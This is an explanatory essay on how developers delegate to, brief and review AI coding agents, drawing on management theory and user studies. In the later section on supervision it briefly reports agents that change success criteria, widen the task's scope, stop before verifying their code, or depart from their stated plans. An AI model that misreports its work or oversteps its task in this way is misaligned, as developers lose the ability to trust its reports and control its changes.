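# Managing AI coding agents like junior engineers: delegation, review and how much to specify

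## What is a coding agent, and what does it mean to manage one?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out software tasks. A developer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent then reads the project's code, edits files and runs commands, repeating these steps until the model judges the task done. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding agent in GitHub Copilot. The developer may write none of the code, but still has to choose the task, explain it and decide whether the result is good enough to keep. Engineers who have managed people often compare this to supervising a junior colleague, and in that sense the developer manages the agent.

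### The loop and the harness

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's Michael Bolin (2026) describes what happens after a developer types a request into Codex. The program puts together a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. It contains the request, standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call. One tool runs shell commands, which are typed instructions for operating a computer. The model replies with either a message for the developer or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

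Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of an agent asked to "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with what they should be. The agent might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error output, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again.

The loop doesn't guarantee that last step. It ends when the model requests nothing more, whether or not the code works. Bolin points out that the main product is often the code the agent has changed on the developer's machine, while the closing message only signals that control has returned to the user. A developer who reads only that message has read the model's description of the work without checking the code itself.

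The harness is everything in this arrangement apart from the model and the computer it acts on. *Coding agent fundamentals*, slides for a 2026 course at UT Austin, explains that the model picks the next step, the harness checks that step against its permission rules and passes it on, and the operating system runs it. Because nothing on the disk changes until the harness passes a step on, a developer can restrict an agent without changing the model. In Claude Code's manual mode, for instance, the developer must approve file edits and shell commands before the harness lets them through.

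The harness also affects the quality of the work. The UT Austin instructors cite an experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, kept the model fixed and changed the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. LangChain changed several things at once, but the largest gain came from requiring the agent to run its code before declaring the task finished. The original agent would reread its code, decide it looked fine, and stop. This is one company's result with its own harness on one benchmark, so the gain may not be as large in other settings.

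The harness also manages what the model can see. A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. When a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. A new session starts without the old conversation. Developers therefore put anything the agent should know every time in a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. The file might list the commands that run the tests, the team's naming conventions and the directories to leave alone. The UT Austin instructors caution that it needs upkeep, since an out-of-date note misleads the agent in every later session.

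How a coding agent delivers its work depends on where it runs. On the developer's own machine, the agent edits files in place, and the developer can inspect the diff, a line-by-line listing of what changed. An agent on a remote server usually delivers a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a description, which stays out of the main codebase until someone merges it. *The future of agentic coding* (Osmani, 2026) describes this process for GitHub's agent. The developer assigns the agent an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests. The agent sets up a temporary copy of the project, writes code on a separate branch, runs the tests, opens a pull request and requests a review. If the reviewer comments that the tests miss a case, the agent revises the same pull request. Programmers were reviewing one another's pull requests long before agents existed, so they already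 know this format.

### From autocomplete to background agents

The first AI coding tools were a kind of autocomplete that suggested the next line of code for the developer to accept or ignore. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a guide for engineering leaders, describes how chat windows inside the code editor came next, followed by agents that could build a whole feature, increasingly on remote servers. The guide links this change to the length of task that models could sustain, citing measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A few years earlier, models could sustain about 30 seconds' worth of work. By August 2025, the leading models could complete tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes about half the time, and newer models have gone well past that. When a task is that long, it starts to make sense for a developer to leave the agent to work on it alone.

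Osmani, a software engineer, names the two ways of working that resulted. A "conductor" steers one agent through a live session and is busy nearly the whole time it runs. An "orchestrator" runs agents in the background, often several at once, so the human effort goes into writing the task description at the start and reviewing the results at the end. Osmani expects both to persist, with the same developer switching between them in a day.

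Estimates of how many developers use agents vary a good deal depending on the survey. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its 2025 annual survey that 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, with 1,100 respondents, the share was 59% and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Of these users, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The question covered work "development or otherwise", so some of the 59% may use agents for things other than code.

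The next annual survey drew over 30,000 people, and Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) puts coding agent use at 66%. That figure appears to be a share of AI users only. If so, agent use would be about 55% of all respondents, roughly level with April, because Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% used at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow had also reworded its question about AI use, so the annual figures are not strictly comparable.

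JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, got much higher numbers when it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026: 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% daily. Job titles do not explain the gap, because the figure for full-stack developers in Stack Overflow's April survey was also 59%. Differences in how respondents were recruited might explain it. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), people choose to take Stack Overflow's annual survey and hear of it mainly through the site itself, whereas JetBrains describes its sample as globally representative. Respondents may also differ in what they count as an agent. It seems safe to conclude only that more than half of professional developers now use coding agents.

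Adoption can also be estimated without surveys, because agents often leave traces in a project's history, such as being named co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes). *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched for such traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had adopted coding agents. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), by the same researchers, sampled projects created after late August 2025 and found adoption more than twice as high, with strong signs that the method still missed some. These figures are shares of projects, so they can't be compared directly with the surveys, but they support the same conclusion.

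A person who manages a coding agent remains answerable for the result and checks it against some standard before accepting it, even if they write none of the code. Not everyone who uses an agent does this. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting whatever code the model produces without examining it, trying the program out, and pasting any error message back in. That may be sensible for a weekend project. The two approaches can be hard to tell apart. A developer who merges a change because a well-chosen set of tests passes has not read the code either, but has checked it in some way. Most developers appear to want at least that much. In its overview of the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while only 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions.

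### Three decisions, and one task briefed three ways

According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), human involvement shifts toward "deciding what to delegate, when to intervene, and what to check" as agents take on more of the work. For a single task, the person decides what to hand over, how much to specify, and how to check the work while the agent is running and afterwards.

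OpenAI advises companies to start by delegating well-specified tasks and to keep ambiguous product requirements and large architectural changes with engineers. Anthropic tells users to "delegate, don't dictate" by giving context and direction and letting the agent work out which files to read and which commands to run. The UT Austin instructors similarly recommend describing the behaviour a user should see and any constraints the agent could not discover from the code. They also want the developer to inspect the diff and the evidence that it works before accepting it. All of this is advice from vendors and teachers, not experimental evidence.

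How much to say is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a web service lets anyone try passwords without limit, so that an attacker can run through thousands of guesses, and the team wants to limit failed logins. The brief, meaning what the developer tells the agent about the task, could be one open-ended sentence:

> Add a limit on failed logins.

This brief leaves nearly everything to the agent, including decisions that have little to do with code. The agent has to decide how many attempts to allow, how long the lockout lasts, what the user sees, and whether to count failures by account or by network address. Counting by address can lock out a whole office that shares one, and an attacker with many addresses can get around it. If the service runs on several servers and the agent keeps the count in one server's memory, an attacker gets the full number of attempts on each server. Any of these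 versions would satisfy the brief. The agent may end its loop with a question instead, but the brief does not require it to.

An outcome brief states the goal, the constraints and the evidence of success, and leaves the method open:

> Attackers are guessing passwords on our login page. After five failed logins to one account within 15 minutes, refuse all logins to that account for the next 15 minutes, even with the right password. Show the same message whether or not the account exists. The limit must hold across all our servers, and other accounts must keep working as before. Ask before adding any outside service. Include tests that show the sixth attempt failing and a correct login succeeding once the 15 minutes are over. The existing tests must still pass.

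Here the developer has decided what users and attackers will experience. The agent still decides where to store the count, which files to change and how to structure the code. It also has to work out what the constraints imply. For example, if the message must not reveal whether an account exists, the service has to count failed logins even for usernames that have no account. The brief does not cover whether a successful login resets the count or whether a password reset lifts the lock. The developer has also, perhaps unintentionally, made it possible for anyone to lock a stranger out by typing five wrong passwords.

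A prescriptive brief lays down the design:

> Create a database table `login_failures` with the columns `account_name` and `failed_at`. In `login.py`, write a function `recent_failures(account_name)` that counts the rows for that name from the last 15 minutes. Call it before `check_password`. If it returns 5 or more, respond with status 429 and the text "Too many attempts, try again later." Otherwise check the password, and add a row if it is wrong. Add a test that makes six wrong attempts in a row and checks that the last one returns a 429.

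Status 429 is the standard web code for too many requests. The agent now has little to decide beyond the wording of the code inside the function, but the developer has to get the design right, and this one does something the outcome brief did not ask for. Suppose the five failures come at minutes 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14. The account locks at minute 14, but just after minute 15 the first failure drops out of the count, the total falls to four, and the account opens again after being locked for about a minute. The harm is small, since an attacker still gets only five wrong guesses in any 15 minutes. But the brief never mentions how long a lock should last, so the agent has no stated goal to check the design against, and the six-attempt test doesn't catch the short lock.

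## What carries over from managing people, and what does not?

Anyone who has run a team has had to choose between briefs like those three. A manager who says too little gets back work nobody wanted, and one who dictates every step saves little time over doing the job alone. Many engineers who have managed people say they face the same choice with agents. The forum post *Every Engineer a Manager* (2026) extends the claim to engineers with no staff, arguing that they too are managers now that agents write the code.

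The people who say management experience helps with agents chose to write about it, and those for whom it made no difference probably had less reason to. None of the writers compared their results with colleagues who had never led anyone, so we can't tell from their accounts whether leadership skill predicts success with agents. The writers do describe what they changed in their own work.

### What people who have led teams do differently

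Oren Eini founded RavenDB, a database company, and wrote most of its code for years. In *15+ years of working with coding agents*, he recalls that he could no longer follow every line once the team grew to somewhere between five and ten full-time developers. He would hand over a feature that felt like two hours' work, wait several days, and get back a design he wouldn't have chosen. Then several teams finished their features within a month or two of each other. He realized that he could have built two or three of those features himself in that time, but not all of them.

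Eini says he is now going through the same thing with Claude, which he compares to "a junior developer who is also a savant". He argues that an agent doesn't have to get everything right the first time, because people don't either. Experienced developers benefit from review, and juniors are worth having even when their work takes several rounds. So he writes the high-level design, tells the agent what the architecture rules out and what finished work looks like, and reviews what comes back. He advises other developers to read project management theory before fine-tuning their context files.

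When Calvin French-Owen started managing engineers at the software company Segment, a mentor told him that his job was "the what, not the how". He gives two reasons for this in *How much of a manager are you?* A manager is seldom close enough to the code to design good solutions, and the engineer who gets paged at 3 a.m. when a system fails should be free to change that system. With agents, French-Owen writes a short specification before any coding starts, but it also covers some of the how, including the framework and even the fields of the data structures. How much he specifies depends on his own knowledge. Where he has few ideas, as with visual design, he gives the agent more freedom, and he says it often finds a better answer than he would have.

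In *Your AI coding agents need a manager* (2026), Osmani, who has also written at length about managing engineers, lists what a brief should contain: the outcome, the part of the codebase where the work belongs, the constraints, what is out of scope, the acceptance criteria, the files to leave alone and a plan for verifying the result. He argues that managers learn to trace most rework to vague goals and unclear ownership earlier on.

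Both men also sort tasks before delegating them. Osmani hands over mechanical work with a clear specification, documentation and low-risk maintenance. He adds checkpoints when a task touches shared interfaces or migrates data. He handles system architecture, security-critical design and the decision whether to build something at all himself, or uses agents there only to explore options. French-Owen sorts by how serious a mistake would be, with one-off scripts and unit tests at the low end and core data models and database migrations at the high end. He was using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, and expected tasks to keep moving from the high end to the low end. His list is best treated as dated, though Osmani still recommended closer supervision for data migrations in January 2026.

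Chris Loy, a former chief technology officer of Datasine, has seen technical leads struggle with the same decision about people. A tech lead is responsible for what the team delivers and is usually its most experienced developer. In *The AI coding trap*, Loy describes the "tech lead's dilemma". Fair delegation gives junior engineers the hard problems they learn from, but limits the team to the speed of its slowest juniors. Under the alternative, which Loy calls mollycoddling, the lead does the hard parts and gives the juniors easy work. This often speeds up delivery for a while, but then the lead burns out and leaves, and nobody else knows how the system works. Loy recommends practices such as code review, small increments and writing tests first, which let less experienced people take on hard work at lower risk.

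Loy recommends the same practices for agents. The developer uses the agents to refine the specification, produce documentation and write tests before implementation begins. Loy argues that vibe coding fails in the same way as mollycoddling. In both cases, the people who later have to maintain the system don't understand it, even though the mollycoddling lead keeps the hard work and the vibe coder gives all of it away.

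A tech lead gives a junior engineer a hard task partly to help them learn, and accepts slower delivery in return. An agent gains nothing from the experience, so the developer can decide what to delegate on the merits of the task. However, the developer's own skills may fade if they do too little hard work themselves.

James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, delegates more of the work than any of the others. By August 2026, when he published *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, he no longer wrote code by hand, and he usually first saw the implementation in a pull request. He starts by giving the agent the goal, his own thinking about the problem, and as much background as he can, including chat threads, documents and past issues. He and the agent then work out a plan in conversation. Russo generally reads the agent's synopsis instead of the full plan, corrects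 whatever doesn't match his expectations, and makes sure the work will be split into pull requests small enough to take in. The agent writes the code and runs the checks. Russo then reads the diff as he would any other developer's and validates the result.

Osmani asks for more evidence before he reads anything. He wants the agent's final message to include test results, the reasons for its approach and the remaining risks, and he sometimes has a second agent review the work. He also tells agents to stop and report what is blocking them if they make no significant progress in 15 minutes. A manager of a distributed team might ask for much the same in a written update.

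### How closely to direct: task-relevant maturity

None of these people uses one style for every task. The standard account of why managers shouldn't comes from *High Output Management* (1983) by Andrew Grove, who helped build the chipmaker Intel. Intel regularly moved middle managers between similar groups, and Grove noticed that neither the managers nor the groups stayed high-producing or low-producing after a move. Output therefore depended on the combination of manager and group. He attributed this to task-relevant maturity, which combines, for the task at hand, a person's drive to achieve and readiness to take responsibility with their education, training and experience.

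Grove's example is an extremely productive sales manager whom Intel put in charge of a factory unit. The new job was about the same size as the old one, but his performance got worse and he seemed overwhelmed. He was as mature as before, but everything about the job was new to him. Grove writes that Intel should have predicted this but didn't, because it had confused his general competence with his competence at the new job.

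How much direction a manager should give depends on the person's task-relevant maturity. When it is low, the manager should say what to do, when and how. When it is medium, the manager should rely on two-way conversation, support and encouragement. When it is high, the manager agrees on objectives and otherwise only monitors. Grove insists that the monitoring never stops, because delegating a task without monitoring it is abdication. None of these styles is inherently better than the others. A sergeant who runs a quiet camp informally starts shouting orders when the enemy attacks, and eases off again once fighting has become routine.

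Grove's scale suits agents well in one respect, because their competence varies so much from task to task. Four engineers used Codex to build the Android version of Sora, OpenAI's video app, in 28 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims four engineers and Codex build the Sora Android app* reports that Codex wrote most of the code, including translating existing iPhone code for Android. But *What OpenAI's Sora Build Teaches Us About Synthesis Coding* (2025) reports that Codex also put interface logic in the wrong places, and that it could not run the app to judge whether the scrolling felt right or a sequence of screens was confusing. On Grove's scale, Codex rated high for translating code and low for judging the interface, within the same project and often on the same screen.

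Grove also expected maturity to grow with practice, and expected managers to speed up that growth because a mature subordinate takes less of their time. An agent's competence at a task changes when a company releases a new model or the developer supplies better tests or notes, not when the agent repeats the task. The 2026 post *AI Manager Styles* describes a progression similar to Grove's. A developer begins by approving every action, moves on to writing specifications and reviewing the results, and may eventually let agents run overnight or call for help when they get stuck. But it is mostly the developer who matures. The developer stops watching each edit after seeing a hundred good ones, and can leave an agent running overnight only after learning to write a plan that will last that long.

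The same post considers risk as well as Grove's variable. It recommends going back to approving every action for security-sensitive code, however good the agent has become. That seems right, because an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 may need no supervision when it writes documentation but close supervision when it changes a payment system.

French-Owen's habit is harder to reconcile with Grove's approach. Grove would base a subordinate's freedom on their competence, but French-Owen gives the agent more freedom where he himself knows less. He also observes that people who know no frontend code tend to lean on the model more. A developer who delegates most freely in an unfamiliar field is delegating where they are least able to monitor the work.

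Grove asked a group of managers to describe their supervisors' style, then asked the supervisors to describe their own. About 90 percent of the supervisors saw themselves as more communicative or more willing to delegate than their subordinates did. Developers' descriptions of how they manage agents should also be treated with some care, because developers may misjudge themselves in the same way and readers are unlikely to have a subordinate's account for comparison.

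### Saying why: commander's intent

Armies have long thought about how to give orders to people who will be out of reach when the plan goes wrong. *ADRP 6-0* (2012), a U.S. Army manual on command, traces the Army's preferred approach to the German *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics", which required officers to do whatever the situation demanded to achieve the larger purpose. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* explains the central idea, commander's intent, by dividing every mission into a task, the action to take, and an intent, the reason for it. The intent matters more, because events can make a task pointless while the reason for it still holds.

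The Marine Corps' example is "Control the bridge in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river." If the enemy starts to cross at a ford upstream, a unit that knows the reason for its task can move there without waiting for new orders, while one that knows only the task will keep holding the bridge. The senior officer prescribes the method only as far as coordination requires, and a subordinate who receives no clear purpose should ask for one.

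A brief can easily do the same by including the reason for an instruction. Suppose the brief for the login limit says to count failures by network address, but the agent sees in the server logs that guesses against one account come from hundreds of addresses. If the brief adds "so that nobody can run through thousands of guesses at one account", the agent has grounds to count by account instead, or to stop and point out the conflict.

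The Marine Corps also says that a statement of intent should be brief, but that advice transfers less well to AI agents. A Marine commander can be brief because the subordinate already shares so much context. *Warfighting* calls this implicit communication, in which people who have worked together for a long time understand a few familiar phrases or even anticipate one another. It therefore recommends long-term working relationships and talking in person where possible. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* similarly lists competence, trust and shared understanding among the Army's principles. Even so, Stephen Townsend, the general then in charge of Army training, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere".

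An agent new to a project has none of this shared background. The developer can still use "in order to" to state a task's purpose, but also has to write down the constraints that a long-serving colleague would remember.

### Where an agent differs from a member of staff

Some writers think almost everything about managing people carries over to agents. Olson (2026), drawing on years in engineering management, says in *Managing AI Like You Manage People* that the skills transfer between people and agents "remarkably well in both directions". In Every's *What AI Is Teaching Us About Management*, Mike Taylor, who built a 50-person marketing agency, calls the techniques identical and treats every prompt he has to rewrite as practice in being a clearer manager.

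In *Engineering management after the cost of code collapsed*, Karim Jedda (2026), a director of engineering for just over three years, checked whether the assumption behind each old rule of management still held after language models made code easy to produce. About half of the assumptions no longer did. The comparison between agents and staff can be checked in the same way, because much of what managers do assumes something about people.

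The management analogy assumes that the other party is a person with a career. Graham Lee, in *Management is the wrong analogy for LLM augmentation*, takes his idea of a good manager from Camille Fournier's book *The Manager's Path*: someone who cares about you, helps you grow and wants you to take their job someday. A language model has no job, goals or career to care about. Lee finds the comparison just as bad in reverse. Users of agents reword a request until they get the solution they already had in mind, and fill their rules files with capitals and emphatic punctuation. A manager who treated an employee that way could expect HR to intervene. Lee recommends that developers treat an agent as a tool and look for the words that make it produce the right output.

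Lee is right about managing the person, but most of the engineers who make the comparison are thinking about managing the work. In *What do managers even do now?*, Cate Huston (2026) watched an engineer with no staff realise that running agents had made them a manager, and set out to pass on the useful parts of the job. Huston leaves out "how to run a 1:1", the regular private meeting between a manager and a member of staff. The useful parts, which don't require the other party to have ambitions, include looking past a single bug to the whole class of bugs, and building judgment into a process so that one can answer for work without being involved in every detail.

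Lee's advice to treat the agent as a tool is more doubtful. During the Sora project, the engineer RJ Marsan broke a wrist and had to talk to Codex instead of typing. Every's *OpenAI Gave Us a Glimpse Into Their AI Coding Playbook* (2025) reports that he got better results by treating Codex like a new coworker than by configuring it like a tool, and that the team eventually followed him. This is weak evidence, since it comes from OpenAI staff using an OpenAI product and nobody built the app both ways. But the result is plausible even if Codex is nothing like a colleague, because people who explain a job to a coworker tend to mention its background and purpose, and a model can use both.

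Managers also assume that people learn. Loy names learning as one of two fundamental differences between agents and junior engineers; the other is speed. Each agent session starts afresh, so a correction lasts only if someone writes it down. Aleksander Stensby argues that developers can still teach their tools over time, much as they would a junior engineer (reported in Eisele, 2026, *Why Senior Java Developers Are Using AI Coding Tools Wrong*). *Working with AI agents*, guidance from Tessl, which sells tools for this kind of work, recommends that anyone who leaves the same review comment twice add it to a guidelines file.

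Adding a rule to the agents' instruction file works up to a point, and in one way it is better than teaching a person, because every agent on the project gets the rule at once. But the team does the learning rather than the agent, and it keeps only what someone managed to put into words. Grove objected to letting juniors learn from mistakes that harm customers. An agent's mistakes may harm customers too, and nobody learns from them unless a developer updates the file.

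It is unsafe to assume that an agent that does one difficult task well can do easier tasks of the same kind, as managers usually assume about people. Eini finds that agents seem to have read everything and can still be ignorant in surprising ways, misreading the intent or producing something "confidently and completely broken". Tessl calls them "capable (but spiky) engineers". Some of the unevenness comes from the harness. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) describes asking OpenCode, a coding agent, to add passphrases to a file-sharing app. It divided the job sensibly into ten subtasks but did them one at a time, although they could have run in parallel. Lynch thinks that harnesses have improved far less than models have. People are uneven too, as Grove's example of the sales manager shows, but Grove thought Intel should have foreseen that failure because the manager had never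 run a factory. An agent has no work history that would give a similar warning, so the developer has to find its weak points by testing.

Accountability mostly carries over, since a manager was always responsible for the team's output. In *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code*, Dubey (2026) applies the same principle at a WordPress agency where agents write much of the code, and one named person owns each change. But an agent lacks a junior engineer's reasons to be careful, who may be embarrassed by a bad change or called at night to fix it. This difference also undermines one of French-Owen's two reasons for letting engineers design the system, which was that they would be woken up when it broke. When an agent has written the code, the call goes to a human who may never have looked at it and who has good reason to want a say in the design.

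An agent's speed is mostly an advantage. Eini would discuss a feature with a developer and review the code days later, whereas an agent can deliver it in the time it takes to get a coffee. He still has the whole problem in mind and can correct a wrong turn before anyone builds on it. A failed attempt also wastes little time, so he can try more radical ideas. Jedda makes a related point that teams requiring consensus before any architectural decision are assuming that changes take a lot of work. But a developer who lets an agent work overnight loses much of this advantage, because a mistake in the plan may go unnoticed until morning. Loy also warns that the time saved on writing code can be spent working out what the agent wrote.

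Finally, people pick up a lot at work that nobody explicitly tells them. Tessl points out that agents miss the hallway conversations and team culture where this happens, and that even a human team couldn't build the right thing from a single chat message. It therefore advises developers to work alongside the agent on hard problems, as a tech lead would, and to write the code themselves when that is quicker, instead of managing from a distance. Russo gives his agents some of the missing context by connecting them to the company's systems, where they can look up usage data and error reports. Much of what used to be hallway talk now takes place in writing, and an agent with access can read it, but it still misses what is only said aloud, such as a promise the head of sales made to a customer over lunch.

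### Is "junior" still the right word?

Loy called agents "lightning fast junior engineers" in September 2025. Within three months, OpenAI's *Shipping Sora for Android with Codex* recommended treating Codex "like a newly hired senior engineer". In August 2026, Russo wrote that his earlier comparisons of agents to junior engineers, and to engineers one grade above, still felt broadly right. He also wrote that the best models can approach senior-level execution on bounded work if they have clear direction and a way to check the result. His default model at the time was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since released its Astra models.

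These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's engineers were talking mainly about how well Codex writes code, while Russo is talking about everything else a senior engineer does. OpenAI's engineers also found that Codex needed direction.

"Junior" is an outdated description of an agent's coding ability. It also suggests someone who will grow into the job with coaching, which was never true of an agent. The word does fit an agent's lack of background, but a senior engineer also lacks background on the first day.

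"Skilled contractor new to the codebase" fits better on all of these counts. A contractor writes competent code immediately, but doesn't know why the billing system has two date formats and needs the scope and acceptance terms in writing. Lee's preferred human comparison is similar. He suggests an outsourcing agency in another country, where the client can't rely on shared norms and has to spell things out. But he calls this "better, but not great", because an agency, unlike a coding agent, gets easier to work with over time and may act on a problem nobody has mentioned. The contractor comparison has the same weakness, because a contractor also learns the codebase over time.

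Thinking of an agent as a junior or as a contractor affects how a developer briefs it and reviews its work. A developer who expects a junior is likely to fill the brief with advice on how to write the code, then search the result for clumsy mistakes. One who expects a contractor will explain who uses the login page and why the team avoids outside services, then check whether the result does what the business needs. For most tasks in late 2026, the second approach is a better use of the developer's effort.

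Neither word would lead anyone to expect that agents keep adding code without considering whether to consolidate what is already there. French-Owen noticed this with Sonnet 3.5, and the weakness has outlasted several generations of models. Tessl tells reviewers to watch for duplicates, and Russo says that agents are still bad at knowing when existing code needs restructuring instead of another layer on top. A good contractor would probably raise that question before starting work, but with an agent, the developer should ask about it in the brief or decide it before handing over the task.

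## How do developers supervise agents in practice?

Eini, Osmani and Russo were describing their own habits, which people can misjudge, as Grove's supervisors did. Researchers have also watched developers at work, interviewed them and analysed records of their sessions. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how developers supervise a single task from start to finish. The researchers watched over Zoom as 19 experienced developers each spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own project, using their usual agent and thinking aloud. One was fixing order bugs in a trading system, and another was moving a blog to a new database. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise, and the researchers combined the diagrams and recordings into a seven-stage framework.

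### From supervising machines to supervising agents

The framework adapts an older one. From the 1970s on, Thomas Sheridan studied how people oversee automated systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, and he called this oversight human supervisory control. In his model, the supervisor plans the job, then teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions it can carry out. The supervisor monitors the machine while it runs and intervenes if something goes wrong, either by taking over or by returning to the teaching step to revise the instructions. Afterwards, the supervisor learns from what happened and uses it in the next plan.

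When developers plan work for a coding agent, they are also doing the first round of teaching. The agent can read the plan as written, whereas a robot needs someone to translate it into commands first. One participant told Park and colleagues, "I did planning, and the planning itself was the teaching." Developers often repeated this stage several times before any coding began, revising the plan themselves or asking an agent to criticise it. Skipping translation saves work, but it probably also removes a chance to notice gaps, such as the missing lockout length in the one-sentence login brief.

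While the agent is running, the developer either monitors it or waits. Monitoring means reading the agent's reasoning, watching its commands and file changes, and sometimes sending it a message without stopping it. While waiting, developers planned another task, looked after another agent or, in one case, watched YouTube. Developers switched between monitoring and waiting during a single run. When they saw a fundamental problem, they stopped the agent and went back to planning.

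Review starts when the agent finishes. These developers thought of it as a separate job, whereas Sheridan treated checking the result as part of monitoring. They read the diff, ran the tests and tried out the feature, often checking in several ways before they were satisfied. If they found a problem, they either taught the agent with a follow-up prompt or fixed the code by hand. A follow-up prompt starts the agent again, so the developer monitors or waits before the next review, whereas a manual fix leads straight back to review.

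The seventh stage, updating assets, is optional. The developer records a lesson in a context file or other document for use in later tasks, whereas Sheridan's supervisors kept such lessons in their heads.

For example, a developer reviewing the login limit might find that the count disappears whenever a server restarts, and prompt the agent to store it somewhere permanent. They might correct a typo in the error message by hand. They might also add a line to AGENTS.md saying that anything the servers share belongs in the database.

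Watching people closely shows the order in which they do things and why, but 19 people are too few to show how common a practice is. The researchers also introduced Sheridan's model before asking for the diagrams, which may partly explain why the two frameworks look alike. A 40-minute session can't include an agent that works overnight. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded ten developers' screens, warns that even a recording leaves some doubt about what the developer was doing, because people may leave a window open while looking elsewhere or read without touching the mouse.

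### What supervision demands, and how developers cope

Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 threads posted on three Reddit forums between May and August 2026, with 12,912 comments in total. They found three demands that came up at several stages.

The first was keeping the work in line with what the developer wanted. Agents changed the success criteria, widened the scope or stalled. Repeated corrections could also push the work off course as the agent built on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also had to enforce standards beyond whether the feature worked, because working code was often repetitive or full of unnecessary checks.

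Developers also had to keep understanding a codebase they had not written. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head." A participant in Vella and Blincoe's *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) had much less trust that colleagues who used AI heavily knew what their own code was doing.

Planning was one of developers' three main strategies for supervising agents, and many put most of their effort into it. They had the agent interview them about missing details, or had two models criticise each other's plans until they agreed. They listed what the agent must not touch as well as what it should build, and defined in advance what would count as done. Some reported that agents could then run for days without interruption. It would take controlled studies to establish whether written plans reduce later work.

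Developers also handed some of the supervision to other agents. They had one company's model review code written by another's, or ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and overcomplicated design. They often read the code themselves only after the agents had dealt with the obvious mistakes. They still did some work themselves, namely small edits that were quicker to make than to explain and work they needed to understand.

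Developers also turned repeated corrections into reusable notes or code. One kept a file of every mistake the agent had made. Others preferred hooks, code that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as after every edit. Hooks still run after the agent's context fills up, when the agent may overlook written rules.

Forum threads show a wider range of problems and workarounds than 19 sessions can, but they don't show how often these occur or whether the workarounds succeed. Nobody checked the claim about agents running for days. The researchers also chose the threads with the most material on supervision. In the 30 threads they coded first, 366 passages concerned review, 204 planning and 73 monitoring. Those counts reflect what people found worth discussing, which may differ from how they spent their time.

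### How closely developers watch a running agent

Interviews also suggest that developers do little monitoring. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Most never followed the agent's reasoning as it worked. They gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they could wait and check the result. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One participant found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't get it back on track, so preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

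Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also took shortcuts when reviewing, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimming the agent's summaries. Some trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. The researchers consider these shortcuts a necessary adaptation, because agents produce more output than anyone can read. That explains why developers take them, but it doesn't make them reliable. For example, a plan describes what the agent intended to do, and the agent can depart from it.

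By 2026, some developers were running more agents while they waited. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organization, recruited because they ran several sessions at once. They typically ran three at a time, and parallel sessions accounted for about 45% of their coding time. These are heavy users, so the figures are weak evidence about developers in general. The participants forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and often found that one had been idle, waiting for them to answer a question. Anyone who runs several agents at once is likely to have the same problems.

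Long and colleagues built a tool that planned the parallel work, kept a log and flagged agents needing attention. In a test with 16 developers, it raised the rate at which they completed short tasks by 63%. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect an agent that had gone wrong.

### What professionals handed over in 2025

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied what experienced developers were willing to delegate. Between August and October 2025, they observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience.

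In the survey, 33 respondents called agents suitable for small, simple tasks and one called them unsuitable. Most who gave a view also considered agents suitable for repetitive work (26 to 0), boilerplate code (25 to 0), documentation (20 to 0), writing tests (19 to 2) and following a well-defined plan (28 to 2). Most considered them unsuitable for complex tasks (16 to 3), existing or legacy code (17 to 3) and business logic that required domain knowledge (15 to 2). Twelve respondents said agents could not replace human judgment, and nobody said they could. Opinion was more divided on high-level design, for which 13 called agents suitable and 23 unsuitable, though some who wouldn't delegate it still liked discussing it with an agent.

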